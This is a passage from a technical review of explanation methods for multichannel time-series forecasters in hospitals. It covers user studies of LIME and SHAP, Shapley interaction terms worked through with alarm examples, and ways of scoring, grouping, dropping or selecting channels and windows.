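The results don't support a conclusion that strong. The researchers asked the groups with explanations whether the explanation had helped them understand the forecast, but asked the other group whether they understood it at all. Someone who found an explanation slightly useful could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Even with explanations, most answers were no. Some participants found the inputs hard to interpret because the researchers had rescaled them for privacy.

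The study also did not test whether participants could predict the model's next forecast or tell when it was likely to be wrong. Such a test matters because the two methods could give conflicting accounts of the same forecast. For December 2018, LIME gave the highest score to the hours that sales staff spent in meetings, and showed them lowering the forecast. SHAP gave the highest score to the previous month's meetings about major clients, and all five of its top inputs raised the forecast. Only three inputs appeared in both lists. Both lists may be correct, but readers could form quite different ideas about the model from them while feeling equally well informed.

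Saluja and colleagues explained ten forecasts without testing any rule for choosing them, so their study provides no evidence about example summaries. Some participants suggested adding global explanations to the local ones. The INSIGHTS clinicians had seen global explanations and asked for local ones as well.

### Satisfaction and performance

The agent studies suggest that people often can't tell which explanations help them, so asking clinicians may not show a hospital which ones to use. When Huber and colleagues added maps to ordinary clips, the average object score fell by half, but satisfaction barely changed, from 3.17 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. In the Pac-Man study by Septon and colleagues, the two groups with bars answered many more questions correctly than the group with HIGHLIGHTS videos alone, yet all three gave nearly the same satisfaction ratings, from 5.34 to 5.39 out of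 7. In the highway study, neither satisfaction nor confidence differed between the four groups.

Ratings are sometimes informative. In the object task, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips raised scores and also satisfaction, which rose from 3.17 to 3.63 without maps (p = 0.021) and from 3.12 to 3.52 with them (p = 0.035). People may find it easier to notice that a video is dull or repetitive than that an explanation has misled them.

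What people say they want can also differ from what they enjoy using. In the study by Saluja and colleagues, 95% of participants who saw no explanations said that explanations would make the forecasts easier to trust, but this group rated the experience higher than either group that saw them. They suggest that the task was simpler without explanations. In the LIME group, 55% said the explanations were good enough for them to trust the forecasts, compared with 32% in the SHAP group. The study did not compare trust with the accuracy of each forecast, so it can't show which group was right to trust them.

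Clinicians face the same difficulty. In the COVID-19 study by Bergomi and colleagues, participants accepted most of the wrong predictions. A hospital that tests example summaries with explanations should therefore record how well clinicians anticipate the forecaster's errors, and treat their ratings as information about ease of use.

### From agents to forecasts

The agent studies are the best available test of the combination, but they used local explainers that a hospital may not be able to run. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs the network's internal values, and reward decomposition has to be part of the agent from the start of training. LIME or SHAP would avoid this problem, but neither agent study used them. Reward decomposition also doesn't carry over directly to a forecaster, which has no rewards. The nearest equivalent would be a model that adds up separate forecasts, such as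 one based on the recent trend and one on the time of day, but a vendor's neural network is unlikely to work that way.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV usually picks different clips for different agents, whereas INSIGHTS picks the same windows for every forecaster. Huber and colleagues found a benefit from choosing clips well, which may therefore be smaller for INSIGHTS unless the hospital also ranks windows by forecast error.

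Games are also easier to judge than blood-pressure forecasts, and most participants in the agent studies had no special training. A clinician may learn more from six examples than a layperson would, and may spot an implausible explanation more quickly. The husky experiment gives some reason to expect this, because its participants knew that classifiers can learn from backgrounds, and nearly all of them understood what the explanations showed.

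A study of forecasting could use the same four groups and show everyone still charts, so that all groups had the same kind of display. It should ask clinicians to pick the model's forecast for new windows, as in the INSIGHTS stock-price study, and to say which forecasts they would rely on. A fifth group could see heatmaps with random scores. If this group trusted the forecaster as much as the groups with real explanations did, the trust would come from seeing a heatmap rather than from what it showed about the model.

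Finding enough clinicians would be difficult, because the four main groups alone would need 520 people at 130 per group. Amir and Amir needed far fewer participants because each one saw every kind of summary. Clinicians could also see all the versions in random order, with a different forecaster each time so that they could not apply what they had learned about one forecaster to the next.

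## Models whose input channels interact

A heatmap scores each channel separately, so it can hide how the model combines them. Suppose three alarms monitor a patient's heart rate and blood pressure. The "both" alarm sounds at full volume, but only if both channels are abnormal. The "additive" alarm adds half the volume for each abnormal channel. The "either" alarm sounds at full volume if at least one is abnormal. When both channels are abnormal, all three alarms sound at full volume.

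A channel's Shapley score is the average amount it adds over every order in which the channels could arrive. With the "both" alarm, the first channel to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1. With the "either" alarm, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. With the "additive" alarm, each adds 0.5 in either order. Each channel therefore scores 0.5 for all three alarms, even though the alarms respond differently when treatment corrects one channel.

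| Alarm | Shapley scores | Volume after correcting one channel | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Additive | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The *interaction term* in the last column distinguishes the alarms. It is

f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

where f(both) is the output when both channels are abnormal, f(first) is the output when only the first one is, and so on. This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the "both" alarm and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the "either" alarm. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes the same limit in general terms: individual Shapley values can't show whether inputs reinforce or duplicate one another.

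### What interaction terms can show

In a model with more than two channels, the interaction term for a pair can depend on the state of the other channels. The *Shapley interaction index* averages this term over those states. According to *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025), a positive index means two inputs complement each other, a negative index means they are redundant, and zero means they do not interact on average.

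An interaction index can average to zero even when channels interact strongly. Suppose an alarm monitors heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds when at least two of them are abnormal. The interaction term for heart rate and blood pressure is +1 when the oxygen level is normal and −1 when it is abnormal, so the index is 0. The same is true of every other pair, and each channel has a Shapley score of one third. An alarm that added a third of the volume for each abnormal channel would have the same scores and indices.

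A term for all three channels distinguishes these two alarms. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives a general formula that alternately adds and subtracts the outputs for every combination of channels in a group. For three channels, it takes the output with all three abnormal, subtracts the outputs for the three pairs, adds the outputs for the three single channels and subtracts the output for none. The result is 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2 for the two-out-of-three alarm and 1 − 2 + 1 − 0 = 0 for the additive one. A group of k channels has 2ᵏ combinations, so the calculation soon becomes impractical as k grows.

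Even with only two channels, the same interaction value can have opposite meanings. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an "either" rule when both inputs are active with a "both" rule when one input is inactive. Suppose the "either" alarm sounds when heart rate or blood pressure is abnormal, and the "both" alarm sounds only when both are. Suppose also that each channel is abnormal in half of the background patients, independently of the other. The interaction term is then −0.25 for the "either" alarm when both channels are abnormal, and also for the "both" alarm when only the heart rate is abnormal. But in the first case the alarm is sounding and would continue if the heart rate recovered, while in the second it is silent and would start if the blood pressure became abnormal too.

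Oh separates such cases by swapping values between the patient and each background patient. For heart rate, the method measures three effects and averages them over the background patients:

- the effect alone, which is the change when a background patient gets this patient's heart rate
- the effect in context, which is the change when this patient's own heart rate replaces a background patient's
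- the effect of the other channels, which is the change when a background patient gets everything from this patient except the heart rate

The interaction is the effect in context minus the effect alone.

| | "Either" alarm, both channels abnormal | "Both" alarm, only heart rate abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heart rate in context | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
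| Other channel | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Label | Redundant | Gated |

The only number that differs between the cases is the effect of the other channel. In the "redundant" case, blood pressure has the effect that heart rate would otherwise have. In the "gated" case, the normal blood pressure blocks the effect of heart rate. Oh's other labels are inactive, standalone, amplified and reversed.

These labels often provide information that SHAP scores don't. On eight tabular datasets, 45–57% of the pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP scores had different labels. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. Oh's method was slightly worse than dedicated interaction indices at finding which pairs interact. The labels worked about as well when Oh calculated them from Shapley interaction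 values, so a hospital could add them to existing software. Oh did not test the labels on time series.

### Hundreds of channels

Electricity, a common forecasting benchmark, has 321 channels, which form 321 × 320 / 2 = 51,360 pairs. At one second per pair, reading the interactions for a single forecast would take more than 14 hours. The intensive-care forecaster from the first section uses about 140 variables, which still form about 9,700 pairs.

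Calculating the interactions also takes time. Like Kernel SHAP, the *Faithful Shapley Interaction* index fits a surrogate to the model's outputs, but it includes a coefficient for every pair of channels as well as every channel. With 321 channels, it has 51,682 coefficients including the constant, and without a shortcut it would need at least that many model queries per window. *TT-FSI* (2026) calculates this index using tensor trains, a compressed way of storing very large tables. Even with a faster calculation, the clinician would still have 51,360 interaction values to read.

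Oh's two-stage search shortens the list of pairs and reduces the computation. It first measures how much each channel interacts with all the others combined, then calculates pairwise terms only for the 66 pairs among the 12 channels that interact most. With 100 background patients, the search needs about 71,000 queries per window, compared with about 5.2 million for all pairs. At a thousandth of a second per query, six windows would take about 7 minutes instead of 8.6 hours. The search can miss a channel whose interactions with different partners cancel out, or one that interacts strongly only in rare emergencies absent from the six windows.

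### Related, useful and used

A hospital might try to shorten the list by keeping only the channels most correlated with blood pressure. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, show why this can fail. They distinguish three properties that researchers often treat as one:

- A channel is *related* to the target if its current value correlates with the target's later value.
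- It is *useful* if adding it to a simple predictor, which already has the target's own history, reduces the error.
- It is *used* if a trained forecaster's error rises when another window's history replaces that channel's history.

Mean and systolic blood pressure, for example, are closely related, so mean pressure may add little to a predictor that already has the systolic readings. A particular neural network could still rely heavily on mean pressure.

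In the main comparison, Choi and colleagues examined 737 pairs of channels with iTransformer, a neural network that combines information across channels. For each target, they ranked the other channels by how much the model used them, how useful they were, and how related they were to the target. A correlation of 1 between two rankings means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation with the ranking by use was −0.125 for usefulness and 0.022 for relatedness. The related channels overlapped somewhat with the five that the model used most, so relatedness has some value as a first guess.

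Three neural forecasters also barely agreed on which channels mattered. The median correlations between their rankings were −0.091, −0.009 and 0.103, although the researchers gave all three the same pairs, windows and replacement histories. Measurement noise probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because one forecaster's rankings were mostly stable when the researchers repeated the test with different replacements or windows. A hospital that changes its forecaster will therefore probably need new explanations, even if the new model uses the same channels and is equally accurate.

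The ranking can also change with how far ahead a model forecasts. Choi and colleagues compared the rankings from a single trained iTransformer at four points between 96 and 720 steps ahead, and found correlations between them of 0.15 to 0.48.

On the Electricity data, with forecasts 192 steps ahead, replacing the histories of all the other channels at once raised iTransformer's squared error at the last step by 53.3%. Replacing one channel at a time raised it by an average of only 0.029% for the pairs tested. If that average held for all 320 other channels, the separate increases would add up to 9.3%. A clinician who tested the channels one by one could conclude that none of them mattered.

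This gap does not prove that the channels interact in the sense of the alarms, because squared errors don't add up even when the channels' effects on the forecast do. Suppose a forecast is perfect, and two channels each shift it by 1 unit in the same direction. Each shift alone adds 1 to the squared error, but together they move the forecast by 2 units and add 4. With hundreds of correlated channels, an additive model could produce a gap as large as the one Choi and colleagues found. Redundancy, as in the "either" alarm, is another possible cause. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would have to compare changes in the forecast rather than in its error.

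The pattern also varies by dataset. On solar-power data with forecasts 720 steps ahead, replacing all the other channels raised the error by 19.4%, and replacing a single channel raised it by 8.8% on average. None of the data came from patients, so the results are a reason for hospitals to be cautious, but they don't provide an estimate of how vital-sign forecasters behave.

### Scoring channels in groups

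Channels that matter together can seem unimportant individually, so one response is to score groups of channels jointly. *GroupSegment-SHAP* first measures how strongly each pair of channels depends on each other in the training data, including nonlinear dependence, and groups the channels accordingly. It then splits each group's record in the window being explained wherever the distribution of its values changes sharply. It detects these changes with maximum mean discrepancy, the measure MMD-critic uses to compare prototypes with a dataset. Each group receives one Shapley score per segment.

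This makes the explanation much shorter. A window of electricity-transformer data with 7 channels and 128 time steps has 896 readings, but an average of only about 24 groups and segments. To test which part of the method helped most on these data, Kim and Park masked the highest-scoring readings first and measured how much the forecast error grew. A larger increase means a more faithful explanation.

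| Channels | Segments | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | Cut where the data change | 25.86 |
| Grouped | Equal length | 23.25 |
| Separate | Equal length | 20.79 |
| Separate | Cut where the data change | 18.15 |

Grouping the channels improved the result with both kinds of segment. Placing segment boundaries where the data change helped only when the channels were grouped. The full method also beat five other SHAP-based explainers on all four real datasets. It had the best score on synthetic data too, but Kim and Park acknowledge that the important patterns in those data had the same group-and-segment form as the method's explanations, which may have favoured it.

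A group score still doesn't show how the channels combine. If heart rate and blood pressure formed one group, the group would score 1 for all three alarms. The score would correctly show that the pair accounts for the whole output, but it wouldn't show whether correcting one channel would silence the alarm.

Another weakness is that *GroupSegment-SHAP* forms its groups from the data, not the model. It groups related channels, but Choi and colleagues found that these are often not the ones a forecaster uses. If two channels are independent in the data but the model needs both, the method will probably separate them and split the credit, as ordinary SHAP does. A hospital could build groups from the interaction terms that Oh's search finds in the forecaster, although nobody has tested this.

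The relationships between channels may also change as a patient becomes sicker. In a synthetic test with such a change, Kim and Park recalculated the groups for every segment. The overlap with the true pattern rose only from 0.531 to 0.545, and the explanations took 1.7 times as long.

### One channel's effect on another's forecast

PAX-TS, by Kreuzer and colleagues, measures how each input channel affects the forecast for every channel. The method slightly raises or lowers one channel around one time step, runs the forecaster again and divides the change in each forecast by the change in the input. It then averages the absolute values of these ratios over all time steps. The output is a table with a row for each input channel and a column for each forecast channel.

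On a dataset from an electricity transformer, the table for the iTransformer model showed that channel 5 affected the forecasts for channels 0 and 2 more than those channels' own past values did. A more detailed chart showed that channel 5's last reading affected the whole forecast for channel 0. A clinician could use such a table to check whether breathing rate affects a vital-sign model's heart-rate forecast.

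The table shows influence between channels, which is different from interaction. A forecaster that calculated blood pressure as 0.7 times the last pressure plus 0.3 times the last heart rate would have a large entry for heart rate, but no interaction. Channels can also interact when the table shows no influence. If both channels are abnormal, changing only one leaves the "either" alarm fully on, so the table would show no influence from either.

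To find interactions, the hospital could calculate the table twice for the same window, once with the recorded oxygen level and once with a normal one. If raising the heart rate by 10 beats lowered the pressure forecast by 12 mmHg in the first table and by 4 mmHg in the second, the effect of heart rate would depend on oxygen. Kreuzer and colleagues tested at most seven channels, and the calculation generally took less than a minute per dataset. With 321 channels, the table would have 103,041 entries.

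### Testing explanations of several channels

To test whether an explainer can handle several channels, researchers need data that require more than one. Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, found that three popular synthetic datasets are too simple. The classes in these datasets differ by a constant added to or subtracted from a block of readings. A linear classifier that ignored the order of the readings labelled every test series correctly, and its weights identified the important block almost perfectly. A linear model has no interactions, so an explainer could score perfectly on these data without being able to detect interactions.

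A better test used videos of people doing the military press, which involves lifting a weight overhead. The eight channels were the heights of the shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips on each side. Classifiers had to distinguish the correct movement from three kinds of mistake. The best single channel gave an accuracy of 60%, and an ensemble of single-channel classifiers reached 65%. ROCKET, a classifier that applies thousands of random filters to the series, reached 87% with all the channels together. This suggests that the relationships between channels matter but doesn't prove it, because an additive model can also need more than one channel.

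Serramazza and colleagues joined the eight channels end to end so that they could use SHAP, then compared SHAP with dCAM, which is designed for neural networks with several channels. They masked the readings that each method scored highly and measured how much the accuracy of three other classifiers fell. On a scale where the best method scored 1 and the worst 0, SHAP scored 1, dCAM 0.33 and random scores 0.07. SHAP ranked the hips last, as experts in the exercise would, while dCAM ranked them first. However, SHAP took 24 hours, compared with 15 minutes for dCAM.

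On a second dataset of people jumping, random scores did almost as well as SHAP (0.99 compared with 1). Serramazza and colleagues suggest that quiet stretches after each jump made the data noisy. A later paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series*, also reports some inconsistency between two ways of evaluating explanations, so a hospital should not choose an explainer based on a single test. Neither study measured whether people could tell from the scores how the channels interacted.

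### Dropping channels

Another option is to build a model with fewer channels. *CAFO* (2024) reports that a classifier with three sensors was 94% accurate, compared with 95% for earlier methods with fourteen. Three channels have only 3 pairs, compared with 91 for fourteen channels, so a clinician could look at every interaction in the smaller model. For forecasting, *Channel Matters* (2024) reports that training on no more than half of the channels preserved the original performance on three large datasets, including Electricity.

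*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) uses local explanations to decide which parts of a time series to drop. Its method, drXAI, trains a fast classifier, explains a sample of its predictions and averages each channel's scores in two ways. One average keeps the signs, so positive and negative scores cancel, and the other uses absolute values. The method ranks the channels by each average, cuts each ranking where the scores level off, and keeps only the channels above the cut in both rankings. For series with one channel, it selects time points in the same way. On real datasets it removed 80–90% of the data, and slower classifiers trained on the remainder were about as accurate as those trained on everything.

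Both steps can discard channels that interact. The faster version of drXAI scores each channel by replacing only that channel, so two redundant channels, like those of the "either" alarm, would both score zero, and the method could drop both. SHAP would reduce this risk by giving each channel half the credit. The signed average can also cancel out a channel's effects. If a high heart rate raises the predicted risk for half of the patients and lowers it for the other half, depending on their blood pressure, its average score will be close to zero and the method would drop heart rate.

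The accuracy results suggest that such losses were uncommon on the benchmarks. But in a hospital, average accuracy could stay the same even if the model lost a channel that matters only in rare emergencies, so the hospital should compare the full and reduced models on those emergencies separately. The reduced model is a new model, so explaining it doesn't show how the original works. Dropping channels therefore helps only if the hospital is willing to use the reduced model on the ward.

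### Replacing whole channels

Calculating an interaction term requires the model's output for patients with only one of the two channels abnormal. If the channels normally change together, such patients may not exist, and an apparent interaction may come from the model's response to unrealistic data.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues choose more realistic replacements in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). To score a sensor, they take its replacement from normal windows in which the other sensors had similar readings. They tested this on a water-treatment plant with 51 sensors, where they knew which sensors had caused each fault. Their method put 54% of the responsible sensors in its top three, compared with 39% for a method that scores groups of sensors and 5.5% for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP did no better than picking three sensors at random,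 which would find 5.9%.

It is easier to check whether a method has found a faulty sensor than whether it has explained a forecast, and the two tasks can have different answers. If mean and systolic pressure almost always change together, patients with similar systolic readings will have similar mean pressures. Replacing one patient's mean pressure with another's from this group would change little, so the channel's score would be close to zero even if the forecaster relied on it. Realistic replacements thus make redundant channels harder to detect. A hospital could calculate the scores with and without requiring realistic replacements, and treat a large difference as a sign that the channel duplicates another.

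Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, replace several channels together. Their method takes a real example from the class the user is interested in and looks for the fewest channels that must be copied from it to change the model's prediction. Copying one normal channel from another patient silences the "both" alarm, while the "either" alarm needs two. The two alarms can therefore be told apart by the number of channels in the explanation, but not by their Shapley scores.

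Ates and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, so they use a greedy search that copies whichever channel helps most at each step. With 321 channels, choosing three takes 321 + 320 + 319 = 960 queries for each real example it tries. But the greedy search can work poorly when channels are redundant. Copying only the heart rate or only the blood pressure doesn't change the "either" alarm, so the search ranks them no higher than an irrelevant channel. A second version starts from random sets of channels, which could avoid this problem. The method is for classifiers, so a hospital would need to define a class for its forecaster, such as a predicted pressure below 65 mmHg.

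### Selecting windows with several channels

All these methods explain a window that someone has already chosen. INSIGHTS chooses windows by how important and how different they are, but Eini Porat and colleagues designed its utility functions for a single series and acknowledge that scoring each channel separately ignores interactions between channels.

A patient has a heart rate of 95 beats per minute and a systolic blood pressure of 95 mmHg. If the hospital sets the normal ranges at 60–100 and 90–140, both readings are normal. With the settings used earlier for the range score, each scores about 2.7 out of 10, so the window would rank below any window with a reading outside its range. However, the patient's *shock index*, which is the heart rate divided by the systolic pressure, is 1.0. This ratio is usually about 0.5 to 0.7 in healthy adults, and a value of 1.0 can be a sign of serious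 blood loss.

Eini Porat and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to use utility functions that take several channels at once. The other is to use *feature maps*, which convert a window into another quantity before INSIGHTS scores it. Here the feature map would compute the shock index. With limits of 0.5 and 0.7 and a steeper curve to suit the smaller numbers (k = 40), the patient's window scores 10.0. A patient with a heart rate of 70 and a pressure of 120 has a shock index of 0.58 and scores only 0.4.

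The other utility functions can use the ratio too. If the heart rate rises from 80 to 95 while the pressure falls from 115 to 95, the two channels change by 19% and 17%, but the ratio rises by 44%, from 0.70 to 1.0. The trend score would detect this deterioration before either channel left its normal range.

A feature map only works for combinations that someone has thought of, and the forecaster may combine channels in other ways. The hospital could instead rank windows by the size of the forecaster's interaction term for two channels. This takes four queries per window: the original forecast, one with each channel replaced, and one with both replaced. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 windows would take less than seven minutes for one pair of channels and about an hour and a half for all 45 pairs of ten channels. This ranking would also make the selection depend on the model.

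#### Too many queues

Ten channels with three utility functions each produce 30 queues. INSIGHTS takes one example from each queue in turn, so a summary of six examples uses only six of them. INSIGHTS starts with the queues whose highest score is largest relative to the spread of their scores, so a channel with one extreme spike could go ahead of a channel that matters more to the clinician. Adding a ratio for every pair of channels would bring the total to 165 queues.

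One solution is to merge the queues by converting each score to a percentile within its channel and keeping the window's highest percentile for each utility function. That leaves three queues, which fill two places each. But each window has ten chances to score highly. If the channels were independent, almost 10% of windows would be in the top 1% for at least one channel, and INSIGHTS would need a longer list of candidates to find varied examples. Leaving out channels that the forecaster doesn't use would reduce this problem. The hospital should test those channels in groups before removing them, because redundant channels can seem unused when tested separately.

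An example summary can also show an interaction directly by using four real windows, as in this invented case.

| Heart rate | Blood pressure | Forecast change in pressure |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | −20 mmHg |
| High | Normal | −4 mmHg |
| Normal | Low | −5 mmHg |
| Normal | Normal | 0 mmHg |

The interaction term is −20 + 4 + 5 + 0 = −11, so the forecast falls by 11 mmHg more than the separate effects combined. The four patients may differ in other ways, so the hospital should check the pattern on more windows. The four windows would also take up most of a six-example summary. No study has tested whether clinicians understand an interaction better from a set like this than from a number.

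#### Distances between multichannel windows

INSIGHTS uses dynamic time warping to tell whether two windows are different. With several channels, it could warp each channel separately and add the distances, or apply the same warping to all channels. Eini Porat and colleagues do not specify which to use, and the choice can change which windows seem alike.

| | Blood pressure | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
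| Window 1 | 80, 55, 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 105, 80, 80 |
| Window 2 | 80, 80, 55, 80, 80 | 80, 105, 80, 80, 80 |
| Window 3 | 80, 55, 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80, 105, 80 |

In window 1, the pressure drops and then the heart rate rises, as might happen when the body compensates for low pressure. In window 2, the heart rate rises first, as might happen when an abnormal rhythm causes the pressure to drop. Separate warping can shift the two events independently, so the distance between these windows is 0, and INSIGHTS would treat the second as a copy of the first. Joint warping cannot align both the pressure drops and the heart-rate rises, so the distance is 50.

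Joint warping can separate windows that differ only in the delay between events. Window 3 has the same order of events as window 1, but the heart rate rises one reading later. Their distance is 0 with separate warping and 25 with joint warping. If the delay varies a lot between patients, joint warping could fill a summary with several versions of the same event. But it still places window 1 closer to window 3 than to window 2, so it seems the better default when the order of events matters.

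The channels also need a common scale under either method. A rise of 2 °C in body temperature is a serious change, but it would add only 2 to the distance at each reading, while a 25 mmHg drop in pressure would add 25. Dividing each channel by its usual spread would correct this, though a clinician might still want to give some channels more weight.

L2GTX, which summarises the typical events behind a classifier's predictions, has a similar gap. It handles one channel and uses a surrogate that adds up the effects of separate events. If a classifier responded only when the pressure fell and the heart rate rose, the surrogate would divide the credit between the two events, as SHAP does with the "both" alarm. To represent the combination, the surrogate would need a joint event, such as a fall in pressure within half an hour of a rise in heart rate. With four types of event on each of ten channels,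 there are 780 pairs before considering which event came first.
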